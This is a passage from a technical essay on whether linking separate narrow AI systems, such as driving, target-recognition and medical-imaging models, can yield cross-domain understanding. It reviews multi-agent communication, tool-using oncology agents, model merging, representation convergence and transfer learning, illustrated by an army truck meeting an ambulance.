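Suppose an ambulance with wounded people aboard has stopped across a road in a war zone. A driverless army truck carrying three specialist systems comes round the bend. The driving system reports an obstacle and selects an emergency stop. The target recogniser, which has 20 classes of vehicle but none for ambulances, reports a light truck. The cancer diagnosis system has no scan to read and reports nothing.

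None of these outputs is wrong, but no system in the truck makes the judgement that a soldier at the wheel would. The soldier would notice the red cross on the door, know that the laws of war generally protect a vehicle carrying the wounded, and realise that its passengers need help.

According to Premise 3, passing results between separate systems does not supply understanding that spans domains. The truck seems to confirm this, but it has two limitations that engineers can change: its systems pass on very little information, and nothing on board can request more.

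### What three outputs can distinguish

Suppose all three systems have an input, and the scan reader gives one of 10 scores, the target recogniser one of 20 labels and the driving system one of 5 manoeuvres. Together, their outputs can distinguish at most 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 situations. That is about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. By comparison, an uncompressed colour photograph with a million pixels takes 24 million bits.

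A program that receives only these systems' outputs cannot distinguish situations that produce the same combination of outputs, however intelligent the program is. For example, a van full of wounded people and a van full of ammunition could both produce "light truck, stop".

Information theory makes the point general. Let *Y* be the fact that matters, such as whether the law protects the vehicle, *X* everything the sensors recorded, *M* the outputs, and *Z* whatever a later program works out from *M*. Each step depends only on the one before it, *Y* → *X* → *M* → *Z*, and the data processing inequality then states that

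*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, later steps cannot recover what earlier outputs threw away.

Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to language models that send each other messages. A program that reads only the messages cannot have a lower minimum error rate than one that has the full context. Tran and Kiela also tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving a single model the same total budget of reasoning text as a group of models. The single model did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest, where neither approach produced useful reasoning.

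The inequality compares a group with one system that receives everything and uses it well. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of when using several models is worthwhile, lists cases where that comparison does not hold. A single model may reason badly over a long text, or the task may need outside tools or separate sets of information. The army truck has no system that could take in everything, so combining three outputs may still work better than relying on any one of them.

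Ten bits would also be more than enough for the decision about the ambulance, since recording whether it is protected takes only one. The outputs omit that bit because nobody designing a scan reader, a driving system or a target recogniser had a reason to include it. Engineers could add an ambulance class and a rule to go with it, but that would handle only this ambulance and not, for example, a farm lorry carrying wounded people under a bedsheet with a cross painted on it.

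### When scores are enough

Two systems can exchange accurate results and still be unable to answer a question that their combined information would settle. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whichever type it knows about. Exchanging those estimates therefore doesn't help, and the agents need to exchange the connector types to find out whether they match. Chu and Shen (2026) built tests of this kind for language models in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* In 60 cases involving connectors, capacities and temperatures, a standard formula for combining the agents' estimates gave 44 right answers. A final model that received the agents' facts instead got all 60 right.

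Passing only probabilities did work in another of their tests. Three agents each had a reading of the same machine's state, each from a different sensor that was 70 per cent reliable. Combining the agents' estimates gave the exact probability for all 32 patterns of evidence, because each reading was separate evidence about the machine's state. The clues in the simplified calculation about the school in Minab were also separate pieces of evidence.

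Judgements that cross domains often depend on how two facts relate. For example, whether a wounded passenger survives may depend on both the injury and the length of the detour. If a medical system reports "probably survivable" and a driving system reports "road probably passable", they have discarded the two numbers that need to be compared, how many minutes the patient has and how many the journey takes.

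### Richer messages

Systems can exchange much more than scores and labels. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each carrying at most log₂ *V* bits, where *V* is the size of the model's vocabulary. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how language models communicate, puts this maximum at about 15 to 17 bits. A 30-token message can therefore carry up to about 450 to 510 bits, enough for "white van, red crosses on both doors, blocking the road, two people on stretchers inside". The 10-bit limit comes from the truck's particular outputs and does not apply to connected systems in general.

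However, the target recogniser could not produce that message even if engineers changed its output format to allow it. It learned to distinguish 20 classes of vehicle and may not represent stretchers distinctly. Detailed messages must come from a system that detects more than its own task requires, such as a vision-language model.

The sending system also has to select the right information. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one model had a table of 16 or 64 repair decisions and another had information identifying the entry it needed. When messages were limited to 64 tokens in total and the first model sent as many entries as would fit, the final model answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the second model first requested its entry, the final model answered all 100 correctly. A compact code that fitted the whole table into one message worked equally well in the 50 cases tested, so requesting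 an entry first helps mainly when there is too much to send.

Receiving complete information did not guarantee a right answer either. The model received all of a compactly coded table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 cases, and it needed a larger allowance for reasoning to answer all 25. Another model, Google's small Gemma, omitted its question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

Models can also exchange the internal numbers from which they produce text. Liu estimates that a single such representation has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, and notes that it can reflect uncertainty and alternatives that disappear once the model picks a word. Raw capacity doesn't measure how much of this information another model can use. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a small adapter that translates one model's internal state for another, and found it 8.5 times faster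 than communicating in text. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which an internal channel matched text and never beat it.

Better scores do not show that the internal messages are informative. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) therefore proposes altering the message, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving a message about some other case. People also cannot read these messages, which would seriously hinder an investigation into why the system in an army truck had identified an ambulance as a target.

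### How a controller works

A fixed chain of programs passes results along in the same order every time, whereas a controller chooses what to do next based on what it has already found. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that does this in a loop, keeping track of the task, selecting tools, observing their results and revising its plan.

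The controller is usually a language model. It starts with a description of the task and a short explanation of what each available tool does and what inputs it needs. The model writes a plan, then a call containing a tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call, changes the plan or writes an answer.

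The specialist tools do not have to be compatible with one another, because each exchanges inputs and results only with the controller. This removes much of the difficulty Voss raises about incompatible architectures and data formats. The controller also does not need to be able to do the specialists' work. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system by Erdur and colleagues in which a language model that cannot process three-dimensional scans itself compares brain tumours over time by running existing imaging programs.

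In the army truck example, a controller that received the labels "obstacle" and "light truck" could query a vision-language model to check whether the vehicle had any markings. It would do so only if it had information suggesting that markings might matter.

### An agent for cancer cases

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a controller of specialist tools for cancer treatment decisions. Three of the tools were neural networks that examine microscope slides of tumour tissue, one for a pattern of DNA errors called microsatellite instability and the others for mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF. Another tool, MedSAM, outlines a tumour in a scan so that software can measure its area. GPT-4 could also request a written report on a CT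 or MRI image, use a calculator, search the web and the medical literature, and consult OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. Before answering, it searched about 6,800 medical documents for passages to cite.

The 20 patients were fictional, most with cancers of the digestive system, but the researchers gave them real scans and slides. For one patient, GPT-4 used MedSAM to outline the tumour in two scans taken at different times, then passed both areas to the calculator, which showed that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it used the slide networks to confirm a suspected BRAF mutation, then looked up the treatment for that mutation in OncoKB.

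Clinicians had listed 109 points that good answers should cover. GPT-4 covered 30.3 per cent of them on its own and 87.2 per cent with tools and documents. Four clinicians also divided its answers into 245 statements and judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. (The paper's abstract gives the resulting 91 per cent as a share of cases, but it is a share of statements.)

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of connecting specialist systems. Without tools, GPT-4 could not examine the images, so it was bound to miss any point that depended on them. Ferber and colleagues also removed the tools and the documents together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. And 20 invented patients are too few to show how the system would perform in a hospital.

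In two of the cases, which matter more for premise 3 than the averages do, the patient's record conflicted with a tool's result about a mutation. GPT-4 pointed out the discrepancy, recommended another genetic test and set out treatments for the possible results. A slide network could not have done this, because it never receives the record. Nobody made the equivalent comparison for the school in Minab in time.

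The slide networks return only a yes or no and a percentage, which is less than 8 bits if the percentage is a whole number. That was enough because oncologists had already established that a BRAF mutation affects the choice of drug. Messages this short work well when people have already decided which distinctions matter, as they have in much of medicine.

### Training the parts together

*A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) describes MedVersa, in which a language model receives images along with a request and either answers in text or calls one of three specialist vision modules. To call a module, the model writes a special marker in its answer. The software then feeds the model's internal representation at that marker into the module, which draws a box around an abnormality or outlines an organ. Because this representation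 can reflect both the images and the request, it gives the module more to work with than a request in words.

MedVersa was trained on 13 million annotated examples, covering 11 tasks and mainly involving chest X-rays. It did better than specialist systems on nine of the tasks. Training on language and vision tasks together improved performance by an average of 4.1 per cent over training on language tasks alone and 3.3 per cent over training on vision tasks alone.

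Zhou and colleagues trained the modules along with the rest of MedVersa, so these gains do not come from joining finished systems. During training, the language model could learn to produce representations that the modules could use, and the modules could learn to use them. A hospital that connected one company's tumour detector to another company's language model could not get the same result.

### Newer agents

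Later work has made controllers better at determining when to rely on their tools. If two programs are each right on 80 of 100 X-rays but never wrong on the same one, a controller that always chose the correct answer would be right on all 100. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a controller to get closer to that ideal. Training rewarded it for being right when most of the tools were wrong, and penalised it equally for being wrong when most of them were right. Across seven sets of test data, accuracy averaged 7.5 per cent higher than with the alternatives, which included individual tools. The Danish comparison of Transpara with a human reader suggested the same benefit from pairing readers who make different mistakes. In both cases, though, the readers being combined all interpret the same kind of image.

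Simple tools can still supply an ability that a language model lacks. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators for specific medical formulas cut GPT-based agents' error rate from 64 to 4.8 per cent.

More elaborate arrangements have had less consistent results. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including some of the leading models of mid-2026, on written summaries of 72 real breast cancer cases. The simplest setup was one model with no tools. The most elaborate let a model create its own team of assistants, each with search tools, and sent the team's answer to a separate fact-checker. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.594 out of 1, with the most elaborate setup.

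In de Almeida and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's scores for four areas of treatment add up to about 0.53 when it works alone and 0.58 when it works with a team. The total for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 0.41 to 0.36 when it could search the medical literature. An oncologist who checked ten answers from a stronger Gemini model working with a team found 75 errors, including 15 wrong recommendations. The scores partly measure agreement with the doctors at a single Brazilian clinic, because a language model wrote the marking criteria from their decisions. This makes the exact figures less trustworthy, but it hardly explains why search tools lowered one model's score.

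How the parts share information may matter more than how many there are. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *TumorBoard* (2026), a system for brain cancer, agents for radiology, tissue analysis, genetics, guidelines and treatment share one record of the patient's case. Each adds individual claims with supporting evidence, and another agent checks for contradictions. When the researchers deleted evidence, the system withheld a recommendation in 84.2 per cent of the cases where giving one would have been unsafe. Removing the shared claims or the checking agent made the system worse in the ways the researchers had predicted. Sharing claims with reasons allows one agent to detect that another has relied on an outdated scan, which sharing only scores would not.

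### Proposals to build generality this way

Some researchers have proposed that general capability will come from many connected systems. The earliest of these proposals is Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a model of coordinated services.

Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork AGI could appear without anyone setting out to build it, largely for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialized ones, and shared communication standards let these models find one another and delegate work. A better controller could then suddenly make a loose network generally capable, or the network might become so without a central controller. People might not notice immediately. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects.

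Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how a division of labour might begin. Simulated agents play simple games in which they do best by taking different roles. Stable roles emerge once the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long agents' identities last, how well agents process signals, how faithfully signals reach them, and how strong the conventions about roles are. Roles may appear gradually or suddenly. The model makes a sudden change in a network more plausible, but the agents only learn who should go first, so it gives little reason to think that specialists would together produce general intelligence.

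In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want engineers to build such a society deliberately. Each member would be a small language model trained on carefully chosen material from one field and on explicit maps of how that field's concepts relate. A small general-purpose model would divide each question and send the parts to the relevant members. To assess a new drug, for example, it would send the biochemistry questions to one model and the legal questions to another. They argue that adding members could bring the society ever closer to the breadth of AGI, and that the society could use far less energy than one giant model.

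The small model in the middle of their design has a difficult task, because it must identify which fields a question involves before it can send anything to them. This is easy for a new drug, since drugs are widely known to raise legal questions. But the message "obstacle ahead" contains no obvious sign that the model should send it to a specialist in the laws of war. If a user has to mention the law first, the user has made the connection for the model.

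### Where the understanding is

A defender of premise 3 can accept these results and answer that the controller, GPT-4, supplied the understanding. It had learned from text about both mutations and drugs, and the specialist tools gave it measurements. Similarly, when a doctor orders a blood test, the doctor still makes the diagnosis, and we don't credit the laboratory machine with understanding the patient. On this view, Ferber and colleagues gave specialist tools to a system that was already general, rather than producing general understanding by connecting narrow systems.

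Ferber and colleagues provide some evidence for this because they also gave the tools to two other language models. The table shows what happened to the 64 tool calls that the cases required.

| Controller | Successful | Attempted but failed | Never attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 39.1% | 42.2% | 18.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8% | 50.0% | 42.2% |

Llama-3 also invented tumour locations and ran calculations on meaningless numbers. The same specialists helped little when the controller was weak. De Almeida and colleagues likewise concluded that extra tools and agents do not reliably make up for a weaker model. These findings weaken the case for putting a small model in charge. However, Llama-3 and Mixtral date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters passed Chu and Shen's test of whether a model requests the right table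 entry.

But GPT-4 did badly without its tools, so the controller alone did not solve the cases either. This suggests another reply to the objection, that understanding can belong to the whole system, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Belova and colleagues cite Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which described intelligence as the joint work of many smaller agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that a group such as a company can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members.

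But this does not show that any particular system understands more than its parts do, and the army truck with its three outputs is also a whole system. Finding out would require testing what the group can do when no member, including the controller, already has all the relevant knowledge.

The truck could carry three specialist models that communicate in text through a controller that only forwards their messages. The driving model outputs a description of a white van with red crosses, stopped across the road. The legal model returns the rule that the crosses mark a medical vehicle, which the law protects unless someone is using it to attack, along with a query about whether anyone is firing from it. The driving model detects no weapons but reports two people on stretchers. The medical model returns a recommendation to call for help and a query about the distance to the nearest hospital.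 Together the models produce a judgement that nobody built in full into any one of them. If they could also handle the lorry with the painted bedsheet, it would be hard to deny that passing results had supplied understanding across domains, at least in the sense of dealing with problems their designers had not foreseen.

The three models in this version are much broader than the original systems. The driving model has to describe details that do not affect its steering, and the legal model needs knowledge of what a stretcher implies. Even in Chu and Shen's connector test, the model that received both facts needed the knowledge that the connectors were supposed to match. Premise 3 is therefore sound for tumour detectors and target recognisers that exchange scores and labels. It fails as a general claim about separate systems because the result of connecting them depends on how much knowledge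 each already has of the others' subjects.

The experiments so far cannot show how little of that shared knowledge would be enough, because GPT-4 in the oncology study and Claude in the breast cancer study had both learned a great deal of medicine before they called any tools. A more revealing test would combine a controller that had no medical training with specialist systems each trained in one branch of medicine, and give them patients whose treatment depended on two branches.

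## Connecting systems by sharing what they have learned

Engineers can try to give one system what another has learned, rather than have the two pass messages. They can combine the systems' parameters or feed one system's representations into the other. Under Premise 4, one system cannot use what another has learned, so nothing the army truck's driving system learned about what vehicles look like could help its target recogniser, let alone its scan reader.

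Some systems reuse what others have learned. EMMA predicted paths more accurately when it started from Gemini's parameters, and RADAR's developers built on an existing language network. But in both cases engineers planned the reuse before they trained the final system, whereas Simon and Voss were writing about finished systems that nobody had designed to fit together.

### The same learning in different places

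A network's parameters start training at random values, which partly determine what each number in the network's representation of its input stands for. Two networks can therefore learn the same thing but store it in different parts of their representations.

Suppose a small network receives *x*, a car's position in feet relative to the middle of its lane, with positive numbers for the right and negative numbers for the left. It has to output the car's distance from the middle, regardless of side. Each of the network's two units multiplies *x* by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then adds the two results to produce its output.

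| Network | Weights of the two units | Representation of *x* = 3 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and −1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 and 1 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B each give the correct output for every car, but a network made by averaging their weights always outputs zero, as though every car were perfectly centred. The units in A and B do the same two jobs, but with their positions reversed, so averaging cancels them out. If an engineer swaps B's units before averaging, the result is network A.

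Larger networks have far more possible orders. A single layer of 10 units has 3,628,800. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms that search for a good match. After reordering the units, researchers could blend the parameters of two large image networks in any proportion without raising the error.

The method failed for networks with few units in each layer. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports the same pattern and suggests that narrow networks may reach solutions that really are different. Reordering also requires two networks of the same design, which a tumour detector and a car's steering software are unlikely to have.

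### Merging models with a common ancestor

Merging works much better when the networks start from the same trained parameters. In *Merging Vision Transformers from Different Tasks and Domains*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023) averaged the parameters of three networks, which classify handwritten digits, everyday objects and satellite views of land respectively. Each task has ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Averaging networks trained from scratch gave an accuracy of 12.2 per cent. Averaging networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model gave 90.9 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent for the three separate networks. This is probably because fine-tuning changes parameters only a little, so a unit that detects curves in the pretrained model still does so in each fine-tuned network.

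A common refinement is to add up the changes that fine-tuning made. If *θ*₀ is the ancestor's list of parameters and *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on are those of the fine-tuned models, the merged model is

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + *λ*₂(*θ*₂ − *θ*₀) + …,

where each *λ* sets how much of a change to include. The choice matters a great deal. Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, merged eight image models this way. Average accuracy was 69.5 per cent with every *λ* at 0.2, but only 19.3 per cent when they added the changes in full.

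In another experiment, they merged 14 models fine-tuned from CLIP, a vision-language model. Three of the models do tasks close to this report's three domains. One detects cancer in small images of tissue, one recognises German road signs and one classifies aerial scenes, though not military targets. The table gives the merged network's accuracy on these three tasks.

| Method | Cancer in tissue | Road signs | Aerial scenes |
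|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.2% | 64.6% | 78.7% |
| AdaMerging | 51.3% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| SAMerging | 86.3% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Joint training on all 14 tasks | 90.8% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

AdaMerging chooses the *λ* values that make the merged network's answers as confident as possible. Confident answers can be wrong, and although the network averaged 87.2 per cent over all 14 tasks, it did no better than chance on the cancer task. SAMerging, Dalili and Mahdavi's own method, instead makes the merged network's answers match each specialist's on a small set of unlabelled images. It came within half a percentage point of joint training on road signs and aerial scenes, but was 4.5 points behind on cancer.

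One network of ordinary size took over most of what 14 specialists had learned, without their labelled training data. This is strong evidence against premise 4 for models with a common ancestor, but much weaker evidence of integration. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) explains that in tests on the same collections of tasks, each task keeps its own output layer and only the layers beneath it are merged. Someone must still choose which output to read, as with the switch on the box of specialists. Ye and colleagues trained a small network to make that choice automatically, but it still assigns each image to a task. None of these tests includes a problem that requires knowledge of both medicine and road signs.

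### Stitching two networks together

Engineers can also train a link between two networks without changing either network's parameters. In model stitching, the first layers of one network process the input, a small trained layer converts the resulting representation, and the later layers of another network produce the output. For networks A and B above, the link would only have to swap two numbers. If the stitched network performs well, its two halves have compatible representations, at least after that conversion.

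Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, review several cases in which separately trained networks were successfully connected. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, which can only rescale and mix the numbers it receives. The language model, which had not been trained on images, could then use what the vision model had learned to caption pictures and answer questions about them.

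That result alone refutes premise 4 as a universal claim. However, training the link required pictures paired with text, such as a photograph of a dog and its caption. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a scan reader and a driving system, because no road scene shows the same thing as a liver scan. A working link is also limited evidence about what the two networks have in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which networks behaved alike even though their internal representations did not match.

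### Whether large models converge

Connecting large networks would be much easier if they tended to learn the same representation whatever their training. Huh and colleagues propose that they do. In their view, photographs and sentences are different records of one world, and models trained on either are approaching a shared statistical model of that world. They call this shared model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

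Their test ignores the order of a network's units and looks at which inputs its representation places close together. Take a set of pictures with captions. For each picture, find the *k* other pictures that a vision model places nearest. For its caption, find the *k* captions that a language model places nearest. The score for item *i* is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common,

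*s*ᵢ = |*N*ᵢ(vision) ∩ *N*ᵢ(language)| / *k*.

Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. An important limit they acknowledge is that different sensors may record different things. Touch, for example, can convey a shape but not its colour.

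The agreement between vision and language models is real but small. Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 for one pair of models with 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, so an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In a set that large, the vision model's nearest neighbour to a car might be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

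Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Like Koepke and colleagues, they found that agreement stays roughly stable if the number of nearest items compared (*k*) grows with the collection. The two teams therefore disagree less about the measurements than about whether convergence requires agreement on fine details.

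Size can also create the appearance of convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with the length of the representations even when the two models are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, which can raise the score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained.

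After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers rather than the best-matching pair, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider wider convergence an open question.

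*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence between separately trained models as overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Even if they are converging, this would help least on the tasks where specialist systems are most valuable. Radiologists, for example, need software to distinguish harmless specks of calcium from suspicious ones, and agreement between separately trained models is weakest on such fine distinctions within a category.

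### Transfer to medical images

Researchers can measure transfer without comparing representations at all. They train a network on a task with and without earlier training on something else, and subtract:

transfer = score with the earlier training − score without it.

For a long time, the standard way to build a medical image reader was to start with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested whether this helped. On photographs of the retina, ImageNet training raised a standard network's AUC for detecting diabetic eye disease from 0.964 to 0.967, and a network about a twentieth of the size scored 0.958 with or without ImageNet training. On chest X-rays, the standard network improved slightly on two conditions and got slightly worse on three, mostly by less than the variation between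 training runs.

Pretraining on photographs helped more when medical images were scarce. When the standard network had only 5,000 retina images to train on instead of about 200,000, it raised the network's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946. Raghu and colleagues also found that the network meaningfully reused only what its lowest layers had learned. They point out that a photograph usually has one obvious subject, while a diagnosis may depend on a few tiny red dots. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) cites other work that attributed the benefit largely to low-level statistics of images.

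Those findings come from a time when networks and training sets were much smaller, and later models have carried over more of what they learned. One example is Merlin, a Stanford model trained on 15,331 abdominal CT scans with their reports and diagnosis codes. In *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) froze the model's image network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it to recognise conditions in chest scans. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, so it can do little unless they already contain the relevant information. Merlin's average AUC was 24.7 per cent higher than that of CT-CLIP and 14 per cent higher than that of M3FM, both trained on chest scans. It equalled that of a third model, CT-FM.

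Abdominal scans usually include the bottom of the lungs, and fluid around the lungs is one of the findings that Merlin detects in them. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), a release from the US National Institutes of Health on the study's publication in *Nature*, therefore overstates slightly when it describes the chest as "completely absent" from Merlin's training scans. Merlin supplied a useful description of the chest scans, but the classifier still had to learn which patterns indicated which disease, using scans that people had labelled with diagnoses.

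Merlin began with parameters adapted from an ImageNet network, and Blankemeier and colleagues found that this helped on every task where they tested it. The number of examples again made a difference. When they fine-tuned Merlin to outline organs using a tenth of the available examples, it beat the specialist program nnU-Net by 4.7 per cent, but nnU-Net was very slightly better when they used all the examples.

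*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers mammograms. It trained a linear classifier on each of 15 frozen image networks, then tested the classifiers on datasets not used to train them. The table gives the average AUC for detecting cancer, reproducing radiologists' five-point rating of suspicion (BI-RADS) and judging breast density.

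| Network | Main training material | Cancer | Suspicion | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaMA | Mammograms with text | 0.718 | 0.646 | 0.865 |
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with text | 0.714 | 0.688 | 0.846 |
| DINOv3 | General images | 0.677 | 0.635 | 0.848 |
| DINOv3 with further training | General images, then mammograms | 0.626 | 0.601 | 0.853 |
| VersaMammo | Mammograms | 0.581 | 0.559 | 0.853 |

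DINOv3 learned from general images, with no special training on mammograms, yet it beat six of the eight mammography networks on cancer and on suspicion. It was only seventh of the 15 on density. The networks' cancer scores are too low for use in a clinic, partly because the datasets define cancer differently and partly because the researchers froze the networks. The result doesn't simply reverse the one from 2019, because the two studies tested different things. Raghu and colleagues let every layer adapt to the medical images, which gave a network that started from scratch a chance to catch up, while Nguyen and colleagues tested how much useful information the frozen representations already contained.

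The two best networks had specialised in mammograms, but neither had learned from mammography alone. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report that they started their model's image network from ImageNet parameters and trained its text network on 219,451 chest CT reports before using it on mammograms. They argue that general medical models often shrink mammograms and so lose tiny calcium deposits. Their specialised model did better than a general medical image network with 13 times as many parameters, so transfer does not replace specialised training.

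### When further training hurts

If earlier training lowers a network's score, the difference in the formula is negative, and the result is called negative transfer. In the table above, for example, further training on mammograms lowered DINOv3's AUC from 0.677 to 0.626 for cancer and from 0.635 to 0.601 for suspicion, while its score for density rose by 0.005. Both drops are larger than the margins of error that Nguyen and colleagues give.

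The network became worse at reading mammograms after training on more of them, possibly because it adapted to one collection's equipment and patients at the expense of more general features. All of the extra images came from that collection, while most of the datasets in the cancer and suspicion tests came from elsewhere. The older DINOv2, given the same further training, scored almost the same on cancer as before but worse on density. Similarity between two domains therefore doesn't reliably predict whether training on one will help with the other, and engineers have to test each case.

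The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. DINOv3 with further training on mammograms might still show positive transfer compared with a network with random parameters, because it would keep much of what it learned from general images. It shows negative transfer only when compared with the version not trained on mammograms. For merged or jointly trained models, the natural comparison is a separate model for each task. An average across tasks can hide serious damage to one of them, as with AdaMerging, which performed about as well as chance on cancer.

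### What scans, roads and battlefields have in common

Simple features such as edges, corners and textures are the most likely to carry over, because they appear in every kind of image. Both the stitching experiments and Raghu and colleagues' study suggest that early layers are the most reusable. This helps explain why training on general photographs can help somewhat with mammograms, even though the two kinds of image look very different.

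Knowledge of shapes and whole objects probably carries over between driving and target identification, since roads and battlefields both contain lorries, people and buildings. A car's camera films a lorry from behind at street level while a drone films its roof, so a target recogniser built from a driving system would need further training, but it should need fewer examples than one trained from scratch. Medical scans have fewer objects in common with either. An X-ray image also shows how much radiation passed through tissue rather than how light bounced off a surface.

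A pattern's meaning does not carry over in the same way. A small bright spot might be a calcium deposit in a mammogram, a headlamp on a dark road or a hot engine in a drone's thermal image. All three networks could use the same unit to detect it, but each would need its own examples to learn what the spot indicated. The right response might be to order a biopsy, leave more room on the road or check who is in the vehicle, and it depends on the consequences of being wrong, which are not in the image.

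Much of this is inference, because there seem to be no direct tests of transfer among the three domains. Dalili and Mahdavi showed that one network can hold skills resembling all three with little loss, but that does not show that learning road signs made it better at finding tumours. A direct test would freeze a network trained only on driving, fit a linear classifier to its representations of mammograms, and compare the result with that of an untrained network of the same design. Testing each pair of domains in both directions would take six such comparisons. The published evidence suggests that transfer is likely to help somewhat between driving and drone images, but probably little, if at all, between driving and scans unless labelled scans are scarce.

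Premise 4 is therefore false as Simon stated it. A weaker version, close to Voss's point about incompatible designs, still holds. Engineers usually cannot combine the parameters of two finished systems unless the systems share an ancestor or at least a design, and training a link between two systems requires examples that connect their domains. Shared representations can make the missing knowledge easier to learn, but they do not supply it. A target recogniser built on a driving network might learn to spot ambulances from a few dozen pictures, but it would still have no information about the law that protects them.

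## Training one model across many domains

The main reply to the four-premise argument is that generality has come from training one network on many kinds of material, so nobody needs to join separate systems. OpenAI built ChatGPT by training one model on a huge range of text, and that model could translate, write poetry and write code without being connected to a separate program for each.

Translation, poetry and programming all involve text, so one network could learn from all of them. Extending the method to scans, cars and robot arms is harder because engineers first have to put the data into a common form. An image is a grid of brightness values, while a movement is a set of joint positions or steering angles.

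### One sequence for words, images and movements

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbered tokens and learns by predicting the next one. Engineers can turn movements into tokens too. Suppose a robot's wrist turns between −90 and 90 degrees. If engineers divide that range into 256 equal steps, each step covers about 0.7 degrees, and a position of 30 degrees falls in step 170, counting from 0. If the text vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, also numbered from 0, they can add 256 more and record this position as token 32,170. The network can then predict a wrist position the same way it predicts a word.

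A network converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. To include images, engineers usually cut them into small squares and train an image network to turn each square into a list of the same length. A single sequence can then contain an instruction, a camera image, a robot arm's next movement and the image that follows.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

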